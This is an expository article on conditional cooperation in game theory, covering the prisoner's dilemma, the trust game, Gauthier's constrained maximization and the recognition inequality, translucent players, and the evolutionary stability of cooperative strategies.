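# Recognising trustworthy partners: translucency, deception and conditional cooperation

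## What problem does a conditional cooperator face?

Conditional cooperation means cooperating only with partners who will do the same. Philosophers, game theorists and biologists study it as one way that self-interested agents might keep agreements each of them would gain by breaking. A conditional cooperator has to tell other cooperators apart from partners who would take advantage of it, usually before either side has acted. The philosopher David Gauthier, who built a theory of morality around this kind of cooperation, described people as "translucent", meaning that others can partly see how they are inclined to act.

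### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday example. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, while Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

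Suppose each values their own cap at 1/3, the other's cap at 2/3, both caps at 1 and no cap at 0. The payoffs are then as follows, with Rose's first.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Rose defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 2/3 by handing over hers and 1 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his cap, she gets 0 by handing hers over and 1/3 by keeping it. She does better by keeping her cap whatever Bill does, so in game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Bill. If both players reason this way, they get 1/3 each, although they could have got 2/3 each by handing over their caps.

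A game has this structure if exploiting a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation, which yields more than mutual defection, which yields more than being exploited. All the prisoner's dilemmas below use the payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are convenient because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the partner's by twice that, 2/3, whatever the partner does.

Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, warns against concluding too quickly that Rose and Bill have been foolish. Both do badly, but neither could have done better by changing only their own choice, which is what makes mutual defection a Nash equilibrium. Rose can fairly reply that Bill's choice, not her own, hurt her. To show that she made a mistake, one would have to show that she could have made herself better off on her own, and not just by acting together with Bill.

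### Where repetition, reputation and enforcement run out

In practice people often cooperate, and the usual explanations assume a different game, such as a repeated one. If Rose and Bill will meet again, she can respond to his defection today by defecting tomorrow, which gives him a reason to cooperate. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit computer strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner among the 14 entries was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move (Milinski, 2026, in *Economic Games*).

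In theory, repetition helps less when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not follow this reasoning all the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviour in long games of fixed length differs little from behaviour in games without a known end, except in the final few rounds. The exception matters here because a final round, like a one-off dealing, has no later round in which to retaliate. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

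Reputation extends the same incentive to dealings with different partners. Milinski describes experiments in which groups alternated between a game about contributing to a common fund and a game in which players needed a good reputation. Players kept contributing, apparently to protect their reputations. But reputation only works if someone sees what a player did and tells the people she will deal with later. It doesn't protect anyone in an anonymous dealing, or against a partner who plans to leave town.

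The third remedy is to punish defectors, either through the state, as Thomas Hobbes proposed, or through the players themselves. Punishment takes effort and money. In the common-fund experiments that Milinski reviews, players who could pay to punish free-riders achieved stable cooperation, but punishment was expensive for both sides and left little net gain, and the gains took many rounds to exceed the expense. Gauthier similarly argues that self-interested people would prefer to avoid the burden of enforcement by Hobbes's sovereign. A court also has to find out what happened, which is hard when the broken promise was informal or the harm is small.

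The remaining case is a one-off, unobserved dealing over something too minor or too vague to enforce. Gauthier simplifies it by imagining people who each know that they will face such a conflict only once in their lives. In that situation Rose can't offer future rewards or make threats, so only a fact about her partner could make cooperation safe for her.

### Dispositions, and how far others can see them

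The relevant fact is the partner's disposition, meaning its standing tendency to choose in a certain way. An exploiter defects whenever it gains more by defecting. It always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, but it may cooperate for years in a repeated game, as long as it gains more from the relationship than from a betrayal. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everybody. A conditional cooperator cooperates with partners it takes to be cooperators and defects against the rest.

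A single choice is a poor guide to whether a partner is a conditional cooperator or an exploiter. A conditional cooperator defects against a known exploiter, just as another exploiter would. In a long partnership, both types may cooperate fully until the last day.

Knowing a partner's disposition does not by itself remove the dominance argument. If Rose cared only about caps and learned that Bill was an unconditional cooperator, she would keep her cap and take his. But if Bill is a conditional cooperator who can also see what Rose is like, her disposition affects which choices she faces, because he hands over his cap if he takes her to be a cooperator and keeps it if he takes her to be an exploiter. Gauthier argues from this that an agent with purely selfish aims has reason to become a conditional cooperator.

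Agents differ in how well others can see their dispositions. An agent is opaque if others can only guess its disposition, transparent if they can see it fully, and translucent if they can judge it better than chance but not with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody claims human beings are fully transparent, but we do often predict one another successfully. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they sometimes have to deliberate in public before they act.

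### Cooperators and exploiters in one population

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Take a large population in which half the members are unconditional cooperators and half are exploiters, and let them meet in random pairs for one prisoner's dilemma each. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and gets 2/3, and meets an exploiter half the time and gets 0. An exploiter gets 1 from a cooperator and 1/3 from a fellow exploiter. The averages are:

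- cooperators: ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0 = 1/3
- exploiters: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3

The exploiters earn twice as much as the cooperators. Changing the mix of the two types does not close the gap, because both meet the same partners on average and only the cooperators give up 1/3 by cooperating. The exploiters stay exactly 1/3 ahead whether cooperators are rare or nearly universal.

If conditional cooperators who recognise every partner's type without error replace the unconditional ones, they cooperate with one another and get 2/3 each. When they meet exploiters, both sides defect and get 1/3, so the exploiters no longer have anyone to exploit.

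- conditional cooperators: ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2
- exploiters: ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/3

The order has reversed, and conditional cooperators now do better than exploiters in any mix of the two. If a share r of the population consists of these perfect discriminators, they average 1/3 + r/3 while exploiters average 1/3. The advantage is tiny when r is 1/100, but it still exists, and a discriminator who never meets another does as well as the exploiters around her. The conditional cooperators gain because their cooperation no longer goes to exploiters. However, fewer acts of cooperation take place, so the average payoff across an evenly split population falls from 1/2 to 5/12.

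This gain comes entirely from discrimination, meaning the ability to tell cooperators from exploiters together with the practice of treating them differently. Merely cooperating less often would not produce it. Suppose the conditional cooperators cannot tell the types apart and decide by tossing a coin. Each then cooperates half the time with everybody and averages 1/3, the same as the unconditional cooperators, while the exploiters average 1/2. In this half-and-half population, the conditional cooperators would still average 1/3 however often they cooperated, even if they defected against everyone, and the whole net benefit of any cooperation would go to the exploiters.

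In the example, the conditional cooperator recognises other players' dispositions without effort or error, and exploiters don't try to look like cooperators, although they would plainly profit by it. Gauthier concedes that a conditional cooperator may err in two directions. She may mistake a willing partner for an exploiter and lose the benefit of cooperating, or mistake an exploiter for a willing partner and be exploited. With the payoffs used here, the second error lowers her payoff by 1/3, and so does the first if it leaves both sides defecting. Unless cooperators are reasonably good at avoiding both errors, he says, their disposition may harm them, and how good they are is an empirical matter.

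### The trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players act at once and both are tempted to cheat, but in many real dealings one side has to go first and only the other gets the chance to cheat. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later has no particular kindness for his neighbour and does not count on his gratitude, so he does not help. The neighbour treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

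Hume's farmer is using what game theorists now call backward induction, which means working out what the last player will do and then reasoning back to the earlier moves. With the cap payoffs, a second farmer who has already received help gets 2/3 by returning it and 1 by staying in bed. If he has received no help, he gets 0 by giving it and 1/3 by staying in bed. He therefore stays in bed in both cases. The first farmer can foresee this, so he is choosing between 0 for helping and 1/3 for not helping, and he doesn't help either, even though they move in turn. *Hume’s Game-Theoretic Business Ethics* (2015) reads Hume's wider account of honest exchange as an early treatment of the same problem, in which self-interested people need to coordinate on a pattern of reciprocal cooperation.

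The trust game strips the situation down further by letting the first player walk away. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, tell it as an investment. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, with which he can make a profit of $40,000. If she declines, nothing happens. If she lends him the money he can split the profit with her or keep her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

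| What happens | Alice (truster) | Bob (trustee) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| Alice trusts and Bob honours the trust | 20 | 20 |
| Alice trusts and Bob abuses the trust | -100 | 100 |

If Bob had the money, he would gain 20 by honouring the deal and 100 by keeping the money, so he would keep it. Alice knows that he cares only about his own payoff, so she declines, since she would lose 100 by accepting and nothing by declining. Both gain nothing, although the deal would have been worth 20 to each.

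Unlike Rose, who would do best to defect even if she were sure of Bill's cooperation, Alice would do better to lend if she were sure that Bob would honour her trust. Her only problem is that she doesn't know whether he will. If she thinks the chance that he will is h, her expected gain from lending is 20h − 100(1 − h), which is above zero only when h exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

This is a demanding threshold, and experiments suggest that a randomly chosen person might not meet it. In the laboratory version, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, the first player sends any part of a sum of money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies the amount before the second player receives it. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) gives the textbook prediction for a single anonymous round, which is that the second player returns nothing and the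 first, anticipating this, sends nothing. Many people behave better than that, though Milinski reports that between 20 and 50 per cent of second players sent nothing back.

Those experiments used different stakes, and sending something back is a weaker standard than splitting a profit equally, so the figures do not apply directly to Alice. They do show that some people honour trust and others do not. Even if four in five would honour Alice's trust, which is a generous assumption, lending to one person at random would cost her 4 ($4,000) on average, so she should decline them all if she cannot tell them apart. An honest Bob then ends up with 0, as a dishonest one does, so he would benefit from letting Alice see that he is honest.

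## How visible must dispositions be for conditional cooperation to pay?

Bob's honesty can win him the loan only if Alice can see it, at least partly. In his 1983 lecture, Gauthier made the payoff from conditional cooperation depend on the share of cooperators in the population and on how well they recognise one another. Chapter VI of his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) expresses this as an inequality, which shows how much a larger share of cooperators can make up for poorer recognition, and vice versa.

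### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier calls his conditional cooperator a constrained maximizer and the exploiter a straightforward maximizer. Under Gauthier's definition, quoted in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993), a constrained maximizer is willing to follow a joint plan if she would do at least as well when everyone followed it as when everyone looked after themselves, and if it gives her roughly the share that Gauthier's bargaining rule would award her. In a single prisoner's dilemma, Mintoff notes, this means she is willing to cooperate. She acts on this willingness only if, given how likely she thinks her partner is to cooperate, she expects to get more by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated.

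With the cap payoffs, if Rose thinks there is a chance h that Bill will hand over his cap, she expects 2h/3 from handing over hers. She would get 1/3 if they both kept their caps, so as a constrained maximizer she cooperates when h is above 1/2. An exploiter in her place would keep the cap whatever the value of h, because keeping it is always worth 1/3 more.

This looks like a reason to be an exploiter. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier compares two arguments about whether it is, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, a 1996 article in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, explains clearly how they differ. The first assumes that the chance of others cooperating is the same whatever one's own disposition, in which case an exploiter never does worse than a constrained maximizer. The second, which Gauthier accepts, makes that chance depend on one's disposition, because partners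 can see it and respond.

The second argument clearly holds for transparent agents, but it clearly fails for opaque ones, because their partners can't see their dispositions and so can't respond to them. Translucent agents fall in between, so Gauthier needs to know how often partners respond correctly.

### Deriving the inequality

Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u'' for mutual cooperation, u' for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers, the rest are exploiters, and members of the population meet in random pairs. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets an exploiter, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. Otherwise both defect.

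A constrained maximizer meets one of her own kind with chance r and an exploiter with chance 1 − r. Her expected payoff is

r[pu'' + (1 − p)u'] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u' = u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

The right-hand side starts from what mutual defection would give her, adds her gains from successful cooperation and subtracts her losses to exploiters. An exploiter gains only when he deceives a constrained maximizer, so he expects

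r[q + (1 − q)u'] + (1 − r)u' = u' + rq(1 − u').

The first payoff exceeds the second when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains from a successful deception with what a cooperator gains from a successful partnership. The second term reflects what cooperators lose to exploiters and grows quickly as cooperators become rare.

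For transparent agents p is 1 and q is 0, so constrained maximizers do better whenever there are other constrained maximizers to meet. For opaque agents p cannot exceed q, because a cooperator who cannot tell the types apart treats both alike. The ratio of p to q is then at most 1, but the first term alone is always greater than 1, since exploiting someone yields more than cooperating with them. Opaque constrained maximizers therefore do worse than exploiters, whatever the population and payoffs.

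In an earlier essay, *Reason and Maximization* (1975), Gauthier had set a much lower requirement. He argued that constrained maximizers must expect more than exploiters because they have some chance of making and keeping agreements, while exploiters have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out that this ignores the losses from occasionally being exploited. The article proposes that the chance of detecting an exploiter, multiplied by the payoff from cooperation, must at least exceed the payoff from mutual defection. With the cap payoffs, a constrained maximizer would have to detect more than half of the exploiters. The full inequality shows that this is only a minimum. If cooperators detect exactly half of the exploiters, q is 1/2 and p/q cannot exceed 2, which is too low in any population that contains exploiters.

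### Why a small minority needs sharper eyes

With the cap payoffs, the right-hand side reduces to (1 + r)/r. The table gives its value for three populations, with two other sets of payoffs for comparison.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | Cap payoffs: u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 | Large gain from cooperating: u'' = 0.9, u' = 0.1 | Small gain from cooperating: u'' = 0.6, u' = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
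| 0.1 | 11 | 2.25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

For conditional cooperation to pay when constrained maximizers make up half the population, they must be more than three times as likely to cooperate with one another as to mistakenly cooperate with an exploiter. When they make up a tenth of the population, they must be more than eleven times as likely.

Suppose a constrained maximizer has 100 dealings in a population where r is 0.1. About 10 are with her own kind. Even if all of these succeed, she gains 1/3 each time, or 10/3 in all. The other 90 are with exploiters, and she loses 1/3 with each mistake, or 30q in all. An exploiter with 100 dealings also meets about 10 constrained maximizers and gains 2/3 each time he deceives one, or 20q/3 in all. Her net gain, 10/3 − 30q, exceeds his only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The limit is this low because she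 meets nine exploiters for every constrained maximizer.

At r = 0.9 the same calculation allows q to be as high as 47 per cent. A constrained maximizer now loses little to exploiters, because there are so few of them. But each exploiter has many potential victims, so however common constrained maximizers become, p must be at least twice q with these payoffs, or a lone exploiter will earn more than they do.

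The inequality also gives the share of cooperators needed, at a given level of recognition, for constrained maximizers to do better than exploiters. If p is five times q, constrained maximizers do better when they are more than a quarter of the population and worse when they are less. The same people, with the same ability to judge others, may therefore have good reason to be cooperators in a town where cooperators are common and exploiters in a town where they are rare.

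In a middle range, constrained maximizers also benefit from cooperating, but exploiters benefit more. Suppose r is 0.5, p is 0.6 and q is 0.3. Constrained maximizers average about 0.38, which is better than the 0.33 everyone would get if all defected, but exploiters average about 0.43. A constrained maximizer who cooperates in this range still satisfies the second part of Gauthier's definition, even though she would earn more as an exploiter, because two-thirds of the partners she cooperates with cooperate in return, and that is enough.

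### What p, q and r take for granted

The calculation treats r as known. Uncertainty about r does less harm than one might expect, because the advantage of constrained maximizers is linear in r, so a guess that is right on average leads to the right choice on average. A biased guess is more dangerous. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximization is the better choice when r is above 1/3. Someone who grew up among honest people and takes r to be 0.5 when it is 0.25 will choose it and lose by it. If she discovers the true value, she has some protection, because a constrained maximizer, by definition, can stop cooperating once she no longer expects to gain.

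It also matters what happens when two constrained maximizers fail to recognise each other. The derivation has both defect, but if each judges the other separately, one may cooperate while the other defects by mistake. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this "accidental exploitation" to Gauthier's model and examines what limits apply to p and q.

With the cap payoffs, such accidents benefit constrained maximizers on average. Suppose they judge each type of partner correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They then both recognise each other in 64 per cent of their meetings, so p is 0.64, q is 0.2 and the ratio is 3.2. By Gauthier's inequality, they must make up more than 45 per cent of the population. But when only one of them cooperates, she loses 1/3 and her partner gains 2/3 compared with mutual defection, and over many meetings each is in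 either position equally often. Counting these accidents therefore raises their average payoff and lowers the share they need to a third. Leaving the accidents out understates the case for cooperation here, though it would overstate it in a game where mutual defection paid more than 1/2.

Allowing for accidents also lets us restate the requirement as a rate of correct judgements. If cooperators are equally accurate about both types, they must be right about 92 per cent of the time when r is 0.1, 75 per cent when it is 0.5 and 68 per cent when it is 0.9. They must be right more than two-thirds of the time in any population. Being translucent is therefore not enough, because cooperators who are right only 60 per cent of the time always do worse than exploiters. Experiments can test whether people judge strangers more accurately than that.

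The third simplification is to treat p and q as fixed, when they depend partly on how cautious cooperators choose to be. Suppose a lenient standard gives p = 0.95 and q = 0.25, while a strict one gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.04. The strict standard raises p/q from 3.8 to 12.5, which is enough for constrained maximizers to beat exploiters even when r is 0.1. But cooperators who use it turn away half of all willing partners. When r is 0.9, it cuts a constrained maximizer's gain over universal defection from 0.28 to 0.15. Agents can also work to change p and q. Gauthier expects cooperators to get better at identifying others and at making themselves known, because they have so much to gain. But exploiters have a similar reason to improve their disguises, and careful scrutiny takes effort.

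Franssen's more basic criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. For such a newcomer, r is fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r is the outcome of their choices, and each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. When p is five times q, the inequality implies that people who expect more than a quarter of the others to become constrained maximizers have reason to join them, and people who expect fewer have reason not to. Either expectation can prove correct, and the inequality gives no reason to hold one rather than the other.

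Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier does not explain how agents internalise the disposition to cooperate conditionally, and suggests that social conventions instil it. On this account, people who deal with one another repeatedly settle into conventions, which spread the information that lets them know one another's dispositions. This is a plausible source of translucency, but it relies on repeated dealings, which Gauthier's one-off case excludes.

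### Knowing that the other can tell

Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other may still fail to cooperate. Suppose Bill is certain that Rose is a constrained maximizer but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that she has recognised him as one. If she hasn't, she will keep her cap. Bill expects 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, from handing over his own cap, and since this is less than 1/3, he keeps it. Now suppose Rose did recognise him but thinks he probably doubts that she did. She can predict that he will keep his cap, so she keeps hers. Although each has judged the other's disposition correctly, they get the same outcome as two exploiters would.

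*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* makes this a general objection to Gauthier, whose condition it calls "far more demanding" than he suggests. Players must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each can do so must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The article reaches this conclusion by modelling the choice as a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s for players who are unsure what their opponents are like. In such a game, each player has a type, such as cooperator or exploiter, and decides what to do based on the probabilities of the other types and the information each type would have. Players who disagree about those probabilities, or about how good the other's information is, cannot work out what to expect from each other.

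In his lecture, Gauthier supposes that a person can reliably identify the other's disposition and can also expect the other to identify hers. These are only the first two steps of an endless series, and the example of Rose and Bill fails at the third.

The objection does not change the algebra, because p is the chance that two constrained maximizers cooperate and so already accounts for failures of this kind. But it does mean that good judgement on both sides does not guarantee a high p. Two people who each judge character correctly nine times in ten, but don't know how well the other judges, may cooperate far less often than their accuracy would allow.

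### Players who think a change of mind will show

A second model of translucency concerns people who think that a switch in their strategy may be visible to others. Someone who has agreed to cooperate and is now tempted to cheat, for example, may think that the change of plan will show on her face. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass introduced the term "translucent players" for such people in 2013. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in one-off games in which defection is the dominant choice.

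In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. A player who intends to cooperate believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switches to defection, the partner will notice with probability α and defect as well.

If she sticks to her plan, she expects to receive b with chance β and to pay c for certain, so her expected payoff is βb − c. If she switches, she saves c, but her partner now cooperates only if he was going to do so and fails to notice the switch. She then expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to

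αβb ≥ c.

The left-hand side is the benefit she expects to lose by switching. The full version of Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2018) gives the proof. If α is 0, the condition fails and she faces the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the benefit is three times the cost and she believes her partner will cooperate with probability 0.8, she should cooperate when α is at least 1/(3 × 0.8), or about 0.42. For the caps, where the benefit is only twice the cost, α would have to be at least 0.625 given the same belief. If b is three times c and she thinks her partner is less than one-third likely to cooperate, no amount of visibility will make cooperation worthwhile, because she has too little to lose by being noticed.

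Laboratory subjects usually play anonymously over computers, so their partners cannot see signs of guilt in their faces. Capraro and Halpern reply that people apply beliefs from everyday life, where partners often do notice such signs, even though these beliefs are "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory. They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and studies in which pictures of watching eyes led people to contribute more to a common fund or to drop less litter. These findings fit the idea that people feel more visible than they are, but the researchers did not measure α in a prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and Halpern list this as work still to be done.

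### How much the model explains

The same reasoning extends to games with more players or more options. Capraro and Halpern set out to recover six regularities that experimenters had found in four games.

| Game | What experimenters found |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation rises with the benefit of mutual cooperation and falls with its cost |
| Public goods game: players contribute to a fund that is multiplied and shared equally | Cooperation rises with the return on each dollar contributed, and with the number of players |
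| Bertrand competition: the firm with the lowest price makes the whole sale | Cooperation falls as the number of firms grows and as the minimum price rises |
| Traveler's dilemma: two people claim compensation, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense | Cooperation falls as the bonus and the matching penalty grow |

Group size is a good test because it has opposite effects in the public goods game and Bertrand competition. In the public goods game, each additional player might notice a switch and stop contributing. Suppose each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, and a player believes that each of the others will contribute with probability 0.8. In a group of four, she should contribute if α is at least 0.625, but in a group of ten, 0.21 is enough. In Bertrand competition, a firm that keeps its price high earns something only if every other firm does the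 same. If it believes that each rival will do so with probability 0.8, the probability that all eight rivals in a market of nine will is only 0.17. If the minimum price is a fifth of the maximum, cooperating is then irrational however visible a switch would be.

To predict how a group of subjects will behave from these conditions, Capraro and Halpern assume that the population contains people with every combination of α and β. Raising the benefit of cooperation then moves some of them past the threshold. The model therefore predicts whether cooperation will rise or fall, but it cannot predict how many people will cooperate without measurements of α and β.

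Translucency is also not the only explanation that fits the six regularities. Some rival models fit them poorly. One, in which players make random errors, implies that at most half will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although experimenters have seen nearly 80 per cent cooperate when the benefit was ten times the cost. But an older model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, accounts for all six. To distinguish this model from translucency, Capraro and Halpern consider a game in which one person chooses who gains a sum of money and who loses the same amount. About a sixth of people strictly prefer to let the other person gain, which the Charness–Rabin model cannot explain. Translucency can, but only with the further assumption that these people think their social group might find out and would approve. Capraro and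 Halpern themselves think several factors probably contribute.

A finding by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offers more specific support. In their one-off prisoner's dilemma, 63 per cent of subjects defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and 90 per cent defected when they knew it. If people cooperated only because they liked to be generous, learning the other's choice should not make so many of them stop. A translucent player has a reason to stop, because a partner who has already chosen cannot react to a change of mind.

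### A leaking disposition and a leaking choice

Capraro and Halpern's player cooperates because she expects to lose more than she gains by defecting. This takes no restraint, so she is not a constrained maximizer. An exploiter who thought his partners could easily see through him would do the same. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with a partner she expects to cooperate, even though she would then do better by defecting. According to MacIntosh's summary of Gauthier's position in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits and, once one has it, to act on it towards others who have it.

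A constrained maximizer who learned that her partner had cooperated would cooperate in return. When Shafir and Tversky's subjects knew the other player's choice, their defection rate was 90 per cent, which suggests that few of them were constrained maximizers towards anonymous strangers. The figure does not show exactly how few, because it combines cases where the other player had cooperated with cases where the other player had defected.

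The two models also rest on different kinds of fact. Gauthier's p and q describe how often people actually recognise one another, and a constrained maximizer who overrates them will lose money to exploiters. The condition αβb ≥ c concerns only what a player believes, but Capraro and Halpern also define an equilibrium in which players are right about how often others cooperate. Both players cooperating can be such an equilibrium, as can both defecting. One cooperating while the other certainly defects cannot, because the cooperator could switch to defecting without making anything worse. However, players in equilibrium can still be wrong about what would happen if they switched. Two people could go on cooperating because each wrongly believes that the other would notice a betrayal, and they would not discover the mistake unless one of them defected.

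In the trust game, Alice lends Bob $100,000 before he chooses whether to keep it. Even if his face showed that he had decided to cheat, she could no longer respond, so a visible choice gives him no reason to be honest. A visible disposition can give him a reason, because Alice can read it before she lends. Suppose she lends to anyone who shows a certain sign of honesty. An honest borrower gains 20 from each loan and a dishonest one gains 100, so honesty pays only if honest borrowers show the sign more than five times as often as dishonest ones. Alice gains by lending only if more than five-sixths of the people who show the sign are honest. If half of all borrowers are honest, this again requires honest borrowers to show the sign more than five times as often. If only one in ten is honest, they must show it more than 45 times as often.

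## With whom should a conditional cooperator cooperate?

Gauthier's inequality divides the population into constrained maximizers and exploiters, leaving out people who cooperate with everybody. If Rose can see that Bill will hand over his cap whatever she does, he is plainly a cooperator. But the advice to cooperate with cooperators does not settle how she should treat him.

### One question or two

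The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes constrained maximization for transparent agents as a single test. Rose asks whether Bill would cooperate if she did, and cooperates if the answer is yes. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson defends a stricter policy, reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator also asks whether Bill would defect if she defected, and cooperates only if both answers are yes. An unconditional cooperator passes only the first test, because he would cooperate even if she defected.

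The table gives each row type's payoff when it meets each column type. It uses the cap payoffs and assumes that everyone recognises everyone else's type without error or expense.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
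| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last two rows differ only against an unconditional cooperator, where the constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2/3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 1. If the four types are equally common, unconditional cooperators average 1/3, defectors 1/2, constrained maximizers 7/12 and reciprocal cooperators 2/3.

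A reciprocal cooperator differs from an exploiter because she cooperates with constrained maximizers, getting 2/3 from them where an exploiter gets 1/3. She would do worse if she were stricter and refused to cooperate with constrained maximizers because they cooperate with unconditional cooperators. They would defect in return, and she would lose 1/3 each time.

### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

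Whether to tolerate unconditional cooperators depends partly on how they affect everyone else. In a population of only constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators, everybody cooperates and gets a payoff of 2/3. The ability to discriminate brings no advantage because there are no exploiters to refuse, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance.

An exploiter gets 1/3 more than a constrained maximizer from each meeting with an unconditional cooperator, and 1/3 less from each meeting with a constrained maximizer. The two do equally well against exploiters. Exploiters therefore earn more than constrained maximizers exactly when unconditional cooperators outnumber constrained maximizers. If 60 per cent of the population cooperates unconditionally and 40 per cent conditionally, a newly arrived exploiter averages about 0.73, against 0.67 for everyone else.

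*Partial Compliance* (Jiborn 2007) makes this argument about a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, it resists any rare new strategy. It must score higher against itself than the new strategy scores against it or, if those scores are equal, score higher against the new strategy than the new strategy scores against itself. Tit for tat ties with unconditional cooperation on both comparisons, so it is not evolutionarily stable. The same is true of constrained maximization in the table.

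The exploiters' success need not last. They harm unconditional cooperators most, and once unconditional cooperators are rarer than constrained maximizers, the constrained maximizers overtake the exploiters again. If agents recognise each other's dispositions flawlessly, cooperation can recover as long as some constrained maximizers survive. Recovery is harder if agents are translucent, because the share of constrained maximizers may fall below what Gauthier's inequality requires.

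Jiborn also expects populations to swing back and forth, but for a different reason. In his repeated game, a cautious version of tit for tat defects first and cooperates only after its partner has. While everybody defects, it is indistinguishable from constant defection, so it too can spread by chance. Ordinary tit for tat can then enter, because it and the cautious version take turns exploiting each other. With Jiborn's payoffs of 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited, each averages 2 a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

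*Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2003) models a harsher version of the process, in which "reciprocators" reduce their own fitness by punishing people who shirk. Plain cooperators don't punish, so they can replace reciprocators within a group. With fewer reciprocators, selfish members shirk more, overtake the cooperators and eventually replace them. This keeps plain cooperators from displacing reciprocators in the population as a whole. In the cap example, discriminating does not reduce fitness, but unconditional cooperators can still spread.

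### A few exploiters as a safeguard

Jiborn's remedy is a small, steady share of defectors. If people occasionally experiment with defection, unconditional cooperators sometimes lose to a defector, while conditional cooperators avoid that loss. With the cap payoffs and a share e of exploiters, constrained maximizers earn e/3 more than unconditional cooperators. At 3 per cent the difference is 0.01 per meeting, which even a modest payoff loss from having to tell partners apart could cancel. Jiborn, who offers the paper as a rough draft, adds that the result depends on how fast people abandon unsuccessful strategies compared with how often they experiment, a question he leaves to computer simulation.

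He finds a similar effect in a model of reputation. Players meet once, and one of them can help the other at a cost c, giving a benefit b. Each carries a label, innocent or guilty, and a player who refuses to help an innocent person may become guilty. The chance that a refusal comes to light varies from one meeting to the next. Jiborn shows that the following policy is stable: help innocent people when the chance of exposure is at least m, and otherwise refuse. The threshold m has to satisfy

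m × (the chance that exposure is at least m) = c/b.

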